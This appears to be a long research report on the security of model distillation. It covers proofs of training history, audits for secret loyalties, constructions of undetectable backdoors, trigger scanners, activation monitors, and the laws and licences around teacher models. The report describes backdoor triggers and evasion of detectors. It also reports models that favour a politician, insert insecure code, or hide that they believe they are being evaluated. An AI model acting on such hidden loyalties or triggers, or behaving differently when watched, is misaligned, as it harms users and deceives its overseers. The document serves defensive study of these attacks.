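Data can also enter through the training program. Someone could write a whole dataset into the program's code without declaring any data, so Liu and Sharma measure and limit the program's size.

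Finally, a hash search finds only exact copies. The system hashes every fixed-length run of tokens, so it can find a passage copied into a longer document, but not one that has been reworded or translated.

### Teachers that already exist

Most of these methods require the trainer to act before or during training, for example by publishing a commitment, fixing the order of the data or taking fingerprints. Nobody can add these steps to a finished run. A commitment published after training is evidence only of what the developer claimed at that point, and the attacks on proof-of-learning show that someone can construct a false history that fits real weights.

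Good records still allow a partial check. The developers of Pythia published many checkpoints and the exact order of the training data, which let Choi and colleagues confirm that the checkpoints fitted the data. But the developers had not used a hash of the dataset to set that order, so the check lacked the main protection that Choi and colleagues propose against an invented history. An outsider could do something similar with the published data and checkpoints of Apertus 1.5, but replaying a whole stage of its training would take a lot of compute.

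Later training is particularly hard to prove when it includes reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training data as it learns, so nobody can commit to that data in advance. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many strong coding teachers have been trained with reinforcement learning, which can shape the habits a student might copy.

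The billing company could therefore hope to check hashes and signatures for its two downloadable candidates, and could replay small parts of the training history of the one that comes with its training data. It can't even check a hash for the closed model, because it doesn't have the file.

### Harmful data with a valid proof

If an attacker's 250 documents were on the public web when a developer collected its dataset, they are part of the declared data. The developer can commit to that dataset, train on it honestly and obtain a valid proof for a backdoored model, because none of these methods examines what a model would learn from the data.

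A proof would still be useful if someone discovered the poisoned documents later. Developers could look up the documents' hashes in other models' training records and find out which teachers had trained on them. Without such records, they would have to rely on each company's account of its training data.

### When another model wrote the data

A training proof treats text from another model like any other file. If Qwen3 wrote part of a teacher's training data, the proof can show that the teacher trained on that text, but not that Qwen3 wrote it or how Qwen3 was trained.

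A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular text. It would also expose resellers that substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer paid for. A developer might need 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, or five million tokens. One system in the survey by Xia and colleagues proves up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a very small model, and would take about 20 days. Another, from the vendor Attestable, handles 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and would take about 26 hours. Proving which model wrote a dataset of this size may soon be practical.

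Knowing which weights generated the text doesn't show how those weights were trained. That would take a second training proof, for the model that generated the text, and a third if that model was also trained on generated text. For Olmo 3 Instruct, a complete proof would need records of every training update from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI as well as from Ai2. A company that didn't record its updates during training can't create those records now.

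## Can testing the teacher replace knowing its history?

A developer might not need a teacher's complete history, because its aim is a student that behaves safely and a history is only indirect evidence of that. No teacher comes with a complete record, and even a proved record can describe training on poisoned data. An audit searches a finished model for hidden behaviour, so it examines the behaviour directly. It works on teachers that already exist and can expose mistakes as well as attacks.

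This argument works well for flaws that show up often, such as Gemma's blackmail and DeepSeek's censorship. It is much less certain that an audit can find behaviour that someone has carefully hidden.

### Audits for secret loyalties

An ordinary backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed behaviour, whereas a secret loyalty to a person or group can activate in many situations and lead to different actions.

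In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could find a narrow secret loyalty in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged harmful acts in favour of one politician when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of such conversations and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without that condition.

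In these black-box audits, the auditor could send prompts and read answers but couldn't look at the weights. Lamerton and Roger tested the auditor at five levels of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Best detection rate in any static test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
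| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician it favours | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | – |

Each static test used ten fixed prompts, with three answers to each. One test asked the model directly about its loyalties. Two others supplied the opening of a passage for the model to continue, one using the model's reply and the other its private reasoning. Another dropped the chat format, and the last had the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. At level 4 the direct questions did best, exposing the loyalty in five of 30 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model and three of 30 from each of the other models. Level 5 has no figure because an auditor at that level already knows everything and would only be confirming the loyalty.

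Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor, which held 20 whole conversations with each model at each level. Up to level 3, the loyalty never became active. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of them. But the smallest Qwen model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations before it had been given any loyalty. Repeating the static tests with other politicians' names was more useful. The 7-billion-parameter model showed loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the politician it favoured and in 4% to 8% for four others.

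An auditor could try every combination of beneficiary and condition this way. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries under 50 possible conditions (both numbers are invented), with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 200,000 conversations, and the real beneficiary might not be on the list.

The loyalties in this study may have been unusually hard to find. They were so narrow that they often did not appear even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. An attacker would probably want a loyalty that worked in more situations, which would also give an auditor more chances to find it.

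### What 30 clean answers are worth

Suppose a test exposes a loyalty with probability r in each answer. The chance that 30 independent answers all look clean is (1 − r)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

A tester who sees no hits in 30 answers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 9.5%. Even that limit is too low here, because three answers to one prompt aren't independent. If they always agreed, the test would amount to ten samples and the limit would be 26%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 independent clean answers, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

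Lamerton and Roger ran five static tests on seven models at each of the first three levels and got no hits in 3,150 answers, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. All of those answers came from models that had a loyalty, but the ordinary Qwen models scored zero too. A score of zero therefore doesn't help an auditor tell a clean model from a tampered one.

More answers wouldn't necessarily help, because the rate r is measured on the auditor's prompts, not the ones users will type after release. If none of the auditor's prompts meets the condition, r can be close to zero even for a model that is loyal in 70% of the conversations that matter.

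### Reading the training data

Examining the training data gave better results. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets from 1 to 5 for how concerning each conversation was.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Number of those that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
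| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

By comparison, the static tests exposed the loyalties of the models trained on these sets in at most one answer in 30, even at level 4. The monitor doesn't have to find every poisoned conversation, because one is enough to start an investigation. It probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations, since 100 random conversations would contain about 12, six and three of them respectively, but the counts are too small to support a precise rate.

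The poisoned conversations were also easy to recognise, because they encouraged things like political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker could write subtler data, and language-model judges found almost nothing in the Phantom Transfer datasets.

This result weakens the case for replacing history with testing, because the training data is part of the history. The billing company could inspect that data for only one of its three candidates. It could run a similar check on the text that any teacher writes for the student, but the check would find nothing if the teacher's loyalty stayed inactive while it wrote.

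An auditor who has the teacher's weights may not need its training data. In a 2025 auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model with a hidden objective, and other teams with different kinds of access tried to discover it. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover it. Sparse autoencoders break down a model's activations into many separate features, which people can then try to interpret.

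Auditing games are valuable because the organisers know which objective they hid in the model, so they can measure how often audits find it. But that success rate applies only to the kind of objective they hid, and a real attacker may choose one that is harder to find.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor from every practical test. Its results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could secretly make the model approve any application if someone changes the last few digits of the requested amount in the right way.

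The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The altered classifier checks whether some small details of the input form a valid signature of the rest, and changes its answer if they do. Without the private key, finding such an input is as hard as forging a signature, so an auditor who can only submit inputs can't find even one on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the auditor has realistic computing power. Further training by gradient descent doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

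An auditor who could inspect the classifier's internals might notice the signature check. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which transform inputs using randomly chosen waves, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer of random units. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that two mathematical problems are hard to solve, Continuous Learning With Errors for the first kind of model and sparse principal component analysis for the second.

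Neither result shows that a poisoned language model is undetectable. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites later proofs that extend the idea to pretrained image models and some deeper networks, but notes that they all let the attacker construct the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison the data has less freedom. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that training can install a hidden condition only if the condition is learnable, and that someone with the weights should then be able to reconstruct it. This gives some reassurance about poisoned web pages, but it doesn't apply to an insider who can edit the stored weights.

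Distillation alone is unlikely to pass the signature backdoor to the student, because ordinary prompts would almost never activate it in the teacher. This protection is lost if the attacker supplies some of the prompts, or if the student starts from the teacher's own weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume that it may contain a backdoor. One remedy they consider is for the trainer to prove that it ran the training correctly, with random numbers it could not choose. Such a proof would be evidence about the model's history. Choi and colleagues attempt something similar with a scheme that derives the starting weights from a hash of the data.

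### Scanning for the trigger

In practice, scanners find many simple backdoors. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produces the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Users of the scanner don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. According to Khilar, it runs the suspect model under 510 different sampling settings and looks for text that captures the model's attention the way a trigger does.

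That is the strongest result for any scanner here, although with only 13 clean models the rate of false alarms could be as high as 21%. The scanner did less well on backdoors for writing insecure code, which is the case that matters to the billing company. The output of these backdoors varies from one answer to the next, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models that had them.

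Khilar's own method reads the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model.

1. Subtract the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
3. Do the same for a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base (five are enough), and work out how far the suspect's score for each token lies above their average.
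4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and report the highest-scoring token that remains.

The third step is essential, because two unrelated clean models rank the tokens in much the same order. When Khilar gave one model the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models (under 400 million parameters each).

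Khilar then tried to defeat the method by training the model to keep the score low, as an attacker who knows about the score could do. The method missed every trigger, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Larger models are also a problem for this kind of analysis. Khilar cites a study in which a related technique separated poisoned add-on weights from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only a little better than guessing at 7 billion (0.65, where guessing gives 0.5).

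The method also depends on knowing the teacher's history. The tester needs the exact base model and a reason to trust it, because subtracting the base model hides any backdoor it already had.

A scanner can help without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for prompts near the trigger. On a version of Llama 2 that turns hostile when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases set off the backdoor. An auditor would still have to notice that they were suspicious and guess the actual trigger, which is easier when it is a word like "deployment" than when it is a customer's name.

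### Reading what the model doesn't write

Another approach is to monitor a model's activations while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes (simple classifiers) that detected almost perfectly, from the activations, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. However, such a probe reacts when the trigger is present, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed student than for auditing a teacher whose trigger is unknown.

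Newer tools translate activations into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The rebuilding fails if the description leaves out something important, so training favours informative descriptions. In a benchmark where automated agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than those without it. They could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

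Ordinary tests can mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in normal use. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool's descriptions also revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Anthropic has since moved its interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, towards this sort of practical safety research. One reason, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

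That judgement comes from people who have full access to their own models and good reason to want the monitors to work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, is similarly cautious. It says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

An interpretability test that finds no misalignment in the teacher is also weaker evidence than one that finds some. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little".

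### How much should a clean audit reassure a developer?

The answer depends on how many tampered teachers the audit would have caught. Suppose that someone has tampered with 20 of 1,000 available teachers, or 2%, and that the audit never flags a clean one. All the numbers in this example are invented. An audit that catches 15% of tampered teachers finds three and passes the other 17, along with 980 clean ones. The chance that a teacher with a clean result is a tampered one is

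17 / (17 + 980) ≈ 1.7%

An audit that catches 90% passes only two of the 20, which leaves

2 / (2 + 980) ≈ 0.2%

The weak audit has barely reduced the developer's risk, while the strong one has cut it to about a tenth, even though the auditor would report finding nothing in both cases.

| Chance of tampering before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 15% | After a clean audit that catches 90% |
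|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.2% | 0.17% | 0.02% |

What a developer knows about the teacher's history determines which row it starts in. A signed file from a known company with documented training might justify starting in a lower row than an anonymous upload. Moving down one row reduces the risk about as much as the 90% audit, so a developer with only a weak audit may gain more from looking for better records. With both good records and a good audit, the two reductions multiply.

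The catch rate also has to apply to the kinds of tampering the teacher might have. Suppose that half of the 20 tampered teachers have simple backdoors, which a scanner catches 90% of the time, and the other half have secret loyalties, which it never catches. The scanner then finds nine and misses 11, so a clean result leaves a risk of about 1.1% rather than 0.2%. Running more audits helps only if they use different methods, because if one set of direct questions misses a loyalty, another probably will too.

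### Auditing the teacher or the student

No published study appears to have run the same audit on a teacher and its student, so the arguments for auditing one or the other depend on what an auditor can access and how strongly each model is likely to show the behaviour.

The student is the model that people will use, and its developer can examine it completely. That matters most when the teacher is closed. The billing company could only send prompts to its closed candidate, but it would have all the weights of a student trained on that candidate's answers. It would also have the student's original base model and could train clean versions for comparison, which Khilar's method needs. An audit of the teacher also can't reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned prompts, or a habit that grew stronger during distillation, as Chaudhari and colleagues' hidden advertisement did on unfamiliar tasks.

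However, a hidden behaviour will often be weaker in the student and so harder to find. If a set of prompts exposes it in 20% of the teacher's answers, an auditor needs 14 independent answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate in the student is 2%, the auditor needs 149. (These rates are invented too.) An auditor who finds a trigger in the teacher can also try it on the student. The auditor can test the teacher before the developer pays for any training, and one audit can serve every student trained from that teacher.

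Unlike a general auditor, the billing company knows what its assistant will read. It could fill its test prompts with the file names, customers and suppliers that appear in its own code, since those are the triggers most likely to come up by accident. But the assistant will also read code libraries written by strangers, where an attacker could put any trigger.

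## What do laws, licences and governments require?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal law requires a developer to find out a teacher's history before distilling from it. The law affects the choice indirectly, by making some companies publish a little about how they trained their models, keeping certain models out of government work, and letting a model's owner restrict what customers do with its output. A developer that follows these rules may avoid a fine or a lawsuit and still know nothing about hidden behaviour in its teacher.

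### Disclosure under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the EU market (the provider) has had to prepare three documents.

| Document | Who can read it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Training method, computation used, and where the data came from |
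| Downstream documentation | Companies that build the model into an AI system | Abilities, limits, and the type and origin of the data |
| Public summary of training content | Anyone | Main data sources, in general terms |

A developer that only trains a student on the teacher's answers doesn't clearly qualify for the downstream documentation, because it isn't building the teacher into anything. The Act also exempts free and open-source models from both the technical and the downstream documentation, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Open models are the easiest to use as teachers, so for many distillers the public summary is the only document the Act guarantees.

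The European Commission's template for this summary has a section on synthetic data, where the provider must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated training data and describe any others that did, including its own unreleased models. Google's summary for Gemma 4 follows this pattern, naming Gemini 3 but not the internal models that may also have contributed.

These names can reveal that a teacher and a student share an ancestor. The rest of the summary is too coarse to help much in judging safety. For example, the provider reports the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens. A provider could fill in every field accurately without knowing that 250 of its documents were poisoned.

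A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This threat makes the summary more trustworthy than a voluntary model card, although the Act doesn't require anyone to check the summary against the training data before publication.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises an EU law that took effect in July 2026 and changed some of the Act's dates. The law postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission could begin fining their providers on 2 August 2026, as planned. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an older teacher may legally have no summary yet.

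### When changing a model creates new duties

A developer that modifies someone else's model can become a provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. A developer that exceeds this threshold has to document its own changes, including any new training data, but not the original model's history.

The billing company would be nowhere near this threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for every token. Suppose that the developer of the company's 32-billion-parameter student originally trained it on six trillion tokens:

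6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

One third of that is about 3.8 × 10²³. If the company trains three times on 8,000 examples of 20,000 tokens each, it processes 480 million tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.8 × 10⁸) ≈ 9.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is about 4,000 times below the threshold. The token counts are assumptions, but no realistic change to them would alter the conclusion.

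The threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork. Someone who fine-tunes a backdoor into an open model and uploads the result would also normally have no duty to document the change, because planting a backdoor takes too little computation to reach the threshold.

### Official tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, publishes evidence about how some possible teachers behave. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, found security shortcomings and censorship. In simulated tasks, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. A company distilling a coding agent from R1-0528 would have good reason to test the student for the same weakness.

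A model's behaviour can also depend on the language it is used in. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was about as heavily censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A developer that tested Kimi only in English could miss most of the censorship. The result doesn't show whether a student trained on Kimi's English answers would censor itself in Chinese.

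Other evaluations mainly measure ability. In April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models. It later tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit software flaws and found that it outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at this in June. Such results help a developer judge what abilities a student could gain from a teacher and how much harm someone could do by misusing that student.

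CAISI's evaluations come closest to evidence of safety of anything governments produce, because they test what a model does. But they cover the teacher and not its students, can miss a backdoor, and apply only to the version CAISI tested.

### Limits on government use

The United States has not banned private companies from using Chinese models, but it restricts their use in government work. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced by AGORA, bars DeepSeek's AI from the Defense Department's systems and from contractors' work for the department. It also covers AI from companies that DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, owns, funds or supports. The department can grant waivers for purposes such as research and testing.

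The Department of Homeland Security separately ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had. The order dates from July 2026, but the public notice appeared only on 20 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies can request exceptions, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

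Congress is considering wider bans. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two, listed in the table's last two rows. A third, the No Adversarial AI Act, would ban all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries in federal systems. It had not passed when *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) mentioned it in October.

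| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | Wording that might cover a distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | Law | Defense Department and its contractors | "Successor" AI developed by DeepSeek |
| Homeland Security order | In force | Civilian agencies | Products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced 1 October 2026 | Federal agencies | Software that relies on a restricted model |
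| Senate defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | Not law as of October 2026 | Defense Department | Models substantially derived from restricted ones, including by distillation |

An American company's student probably isn't a "successor" under section 1532, because DeepSeek didn't develop it. The Homeland Security order clearly covers a product that runs DeepSeek's model, but the quoted phrase leaves it unclear whether the order also covers a student that was merely trained on DeepSeek's text. On the broadest reading, it could cover Olmo 3, an American model, because DeepSeek R1 wrote some of its training answers. A company that sells to civilian agencies would need to ask them whether the order covers its model, and it would need a good lineage record to know that the question arises.

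Section 1651 would settle the general point by naming distillation. Its list of companies includes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so many open models would have at least one restricted model in their training history. Lawyers would then have to argue about how much influence counts as "substantially derived".

These bans depend on who developed a model rather than how it behaves. An agency might have to reject CTGT's student, even though it learned financial reasoning from DeepSeek without becoming more censored. The same rules would allow a copy of an American model to which a stranger had added a backdoor. A teacher's absence from a banned list is therefore evidence of compliance, but it tells us almost nothing about whether the teacher is safe.

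The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, works in a similar way. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back from adding DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China, a reason unrelated to the model's behaviour.

### Permission to train on a model's output

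A teacher's owner may forbid distillation even where the law allows it. Meta's April 2024 licence for Llama 3 bars users from employing the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 3 itself and models derived from it. A developer can therefore train a Llama 3 student on a Llama 3 teacher's answers, but not a Qwen student. Subliminal transfer is also likely to be strongest in the permitted case, where the teacher and student are both Llama 3 models.

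Meta dropped this restriction three months later. The Llama 3.1 licence allows training on the model's output, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Developers can't determine which terms apply from a record that says only "Llama". Restrictions can also reach a model through intermediate tools, as in the path that ModSleuth traced from Llama 3 to SmolLM3.

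Providers of closed models usually set their limits in a contract. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models, unless Anthropic approves. The billing company would use its assistant only internally, but it would be training a replacement for a coding assistant that Anthropic sells. Whether that counts as competing is open to argument. With any closed teacher, it is sensible to get written permission and keep a copy of the terms in force on the day the data was collected.

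A contract binds the people who agreed to it. Someone who finds a closed model's answers in a public dataset may never have accepted the provider's terms, and it isn't clear what claim the provider would have against them. The Institute for Law & AI questions the common assumption that distillation is a form of theft.

Providers also act against distillation without going to court. Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic described new defences, including detecting bulk extraction, cutting suspected customers' quotas and closing accounts. Anthropic put the rate of false alarms below 0.1% and acknowledged that legitimate users might face disruption. A developer that plans to collect thousands of answers from a closed teacher could lose access partway through, even if it has a good argument that the contract allows the collection.

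Terms can also change with each release, so permission to distil from one version of a model doesn't guarantee permission to distil from the next. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

A permissive licence doesn't make a teacher safe. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed others to distil from it, but R1-0528 did badly in CAISI's security tests. A licence also can't grant rights that belong to someone else. If DeepSeek trained on another company's output without permission, its licence would not remove that company's objection.

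### Why a developer might hide a teacher

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling from their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September 2026 three US security agencies named six Chinese companies, listed the models each had targeted and explained how each had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

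A developer that trained on another company's output without permission has a reason to leave this out of its records. A blank entry for other models may therefore mean that the developer used none or that it doesn't want to name them. A declared teacher is more believable, since a company gains little by inventing a dependency that could bring it legal trouble. Methods for detecting distillation can sometimes identify an undeclared teacher, but only if the tester can include that teacher among the candidates.

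Stronger penalties could make the omissions worse. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of those responsible for extracting models' capabilities and authorise sanctions against them. A House committee advanced the bill in April 2026. In July it was still not law, and Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) supported its aim but argued that it needed changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. A separate bill from the same month would let companies share information about extraction attacks, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Neither bill gives an honest developer a reason to publish more about its own model's ancestors.

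### Should lineage disclosure be mandatory?

A model's lineage is hard to recover later. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committee examined Anysphere, the developer of Cursor, whose Composer 2 launched without any mention of Kimi. Its report argues for reducing the use of Chinese models, but the problem is the same for a flawed model from any country. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular teacher, the developers of models distilled from its students might never learn that they were affected.

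Voluntary disclosure works poorly because small gaps in the record compound as each model is distilled from the last. No single developer can fix this, which is the strongest reason for a common rule.

Companies object that lineage is a trade secret, because a list of the models that wrote, filtered and graded their training data would show competitors part of their method. xAI made a similar argument about datasets in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The objection is much stronger against publishing exact data mixtures than against naming the models involved. The EU already requires those names in the public summary, at least for models on the market. Confidential disclosure to a regulator would protect more secrets, but a developer choosing a teacher couldn't read it.

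The amount of work depends on how far back the duty extends. Olmo 3 Instruct has at least 409 ancestors. If checking each one took half an hour (an invented figure), a developer would need more than 200 hours for one model, and would still find nothing where earlier developers had kept no records. Declaring only the models and datasets that the developer used directly would take far less work. Others could then link the declarations into a chain, provided that everyone identified the exact versions.

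The objection that such rules would harm open research is harder to answer. Volunteers share many of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, and some would stop if they could be fined for a mistake in a form. Exempting them would protect open research, but it would also exempt the anonymous uploads for which a record is most needed. Sharing sites could instead label such models as having no declared lineage. This wouldn't make the models safer, but developers would see that the information was missing.

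A mandatory declaration can also be false. A company that cares only about money will hide a teacher if the expected fine is smaller than what it gains by hiding it. Suppose that admitting to an unauthorised teacher would cost a company €5 million in lost contracts, and that the maximum fine for a false summary is €15 million. Honesty pays only if the chance of getting caught is above

5 / 15 ≈ 33%

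Current detection methods may not reach that level for a closed model with hidden reasoning. Larger fines would help, and so would protecting companies that admit to past distillation. But such protection would amount to an amnesty, and the companies whose models were copied would have good reason to oppose it.

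## How should a developer decide whether to use a teacher?

A developer will never have complete evidence about a teacher, so it has to decide which gaps it can accept. There are good arguments for insisting on a documented history, for judging the finished student by its behaviour, and for accepting an unknown history but limiting what can pass to the student.

### The case for requiring a documented history

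A test can find only the behaviour that its prompts bring out, but poisoned text is in the training data whether or not anyone knows the trigger. This is why Lamerton and Roger found more by reading data than by questioning models. On this view, a developer should reject a teacher whose training history it can't read, however well the teacher performs.

Records also remain useful after the decision. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend logging every change a developer makes to its data, so that investigators can trace a later problem to its source. They describe a scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons the public code that a coding agent learns from. The agent adds subtle bugs only to American software, at a rate low enough to look normal, and its developer takes nine months to notice. Tests before release would probably miss such an agent.

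NCSC-NZ's official guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, likewise recommends preferring models whose documentation lists data sources and known limitations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it with agencies from seven other countries, including New Zealand. The guidance also notes that a trusted source doesn't remove all risk, and an honest developer can't document poisoning it never noticed.

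### The case for judging the student

People will use the student, and its behaviour can harm them. A developer can't use a teacher's record to predict how much of a trait will pass to the student, or to detect a backdoor that came from somebody else's prompts.

Reputation is also a poor substitute for measurement. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a project that chose its teacher by testing the candidates on independently labelled data. No teacher supplied those labels, because a student's score on teacher-labelled data would measure only its agreement with the teacher.

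Konig and colleagues urge developers who use outside teachers to run adversarial safety tests even when the training data looks harmless. Anthropic warns companies training on model outputs that filtering may not stop unwanted traits "even in principle".

Audits do worst on hidden behaviour, which is the weakness of this approach. Draganov and colleagues audited students that had acquired a liking for Reagan. After direct questions, a judge model flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions did substantially worse on students that favoured Catholicism only when a prompt hinted at Reagan. Petri, the automated auditor, barely distinguished either kind of student from the clean model.

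### The case for limiting what can pass

A developer that trusts neither the records nor the audits still controls the prompts, the channel, the student's base model and what the student may do after release. These controls work even when nobody could fully document the teacher. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar approach to deployed models, which they call AI control. They suggest assuming that a model may be compromised, then monitoring it, narrowing its tasks and isolating it.

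Unwanted habits are hard to keep out because the developer wants the student to learn a skill from the teacher. A coding teacher has to write code, and if it tends to write insecure code, the student can learn that habit from the same examples that teach it to program.

### How likely is tampering, and how much do audits miss?

The three approaches agree on common flaws, since any developer can test whether an assistant deletes files too readily. They disagree about hidden ones. A rough formula shows why:

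expected loss = t × s × m × L

Here t is the chance that someone has tampered with the teacher, s is the chance that the behaviour passes to the student, m is the chance that the audit misses it, and L is the resulting loss. Better records lower t, limits on transfer lower s, a better audit lowers m, and tighter permissions for the student lower L.

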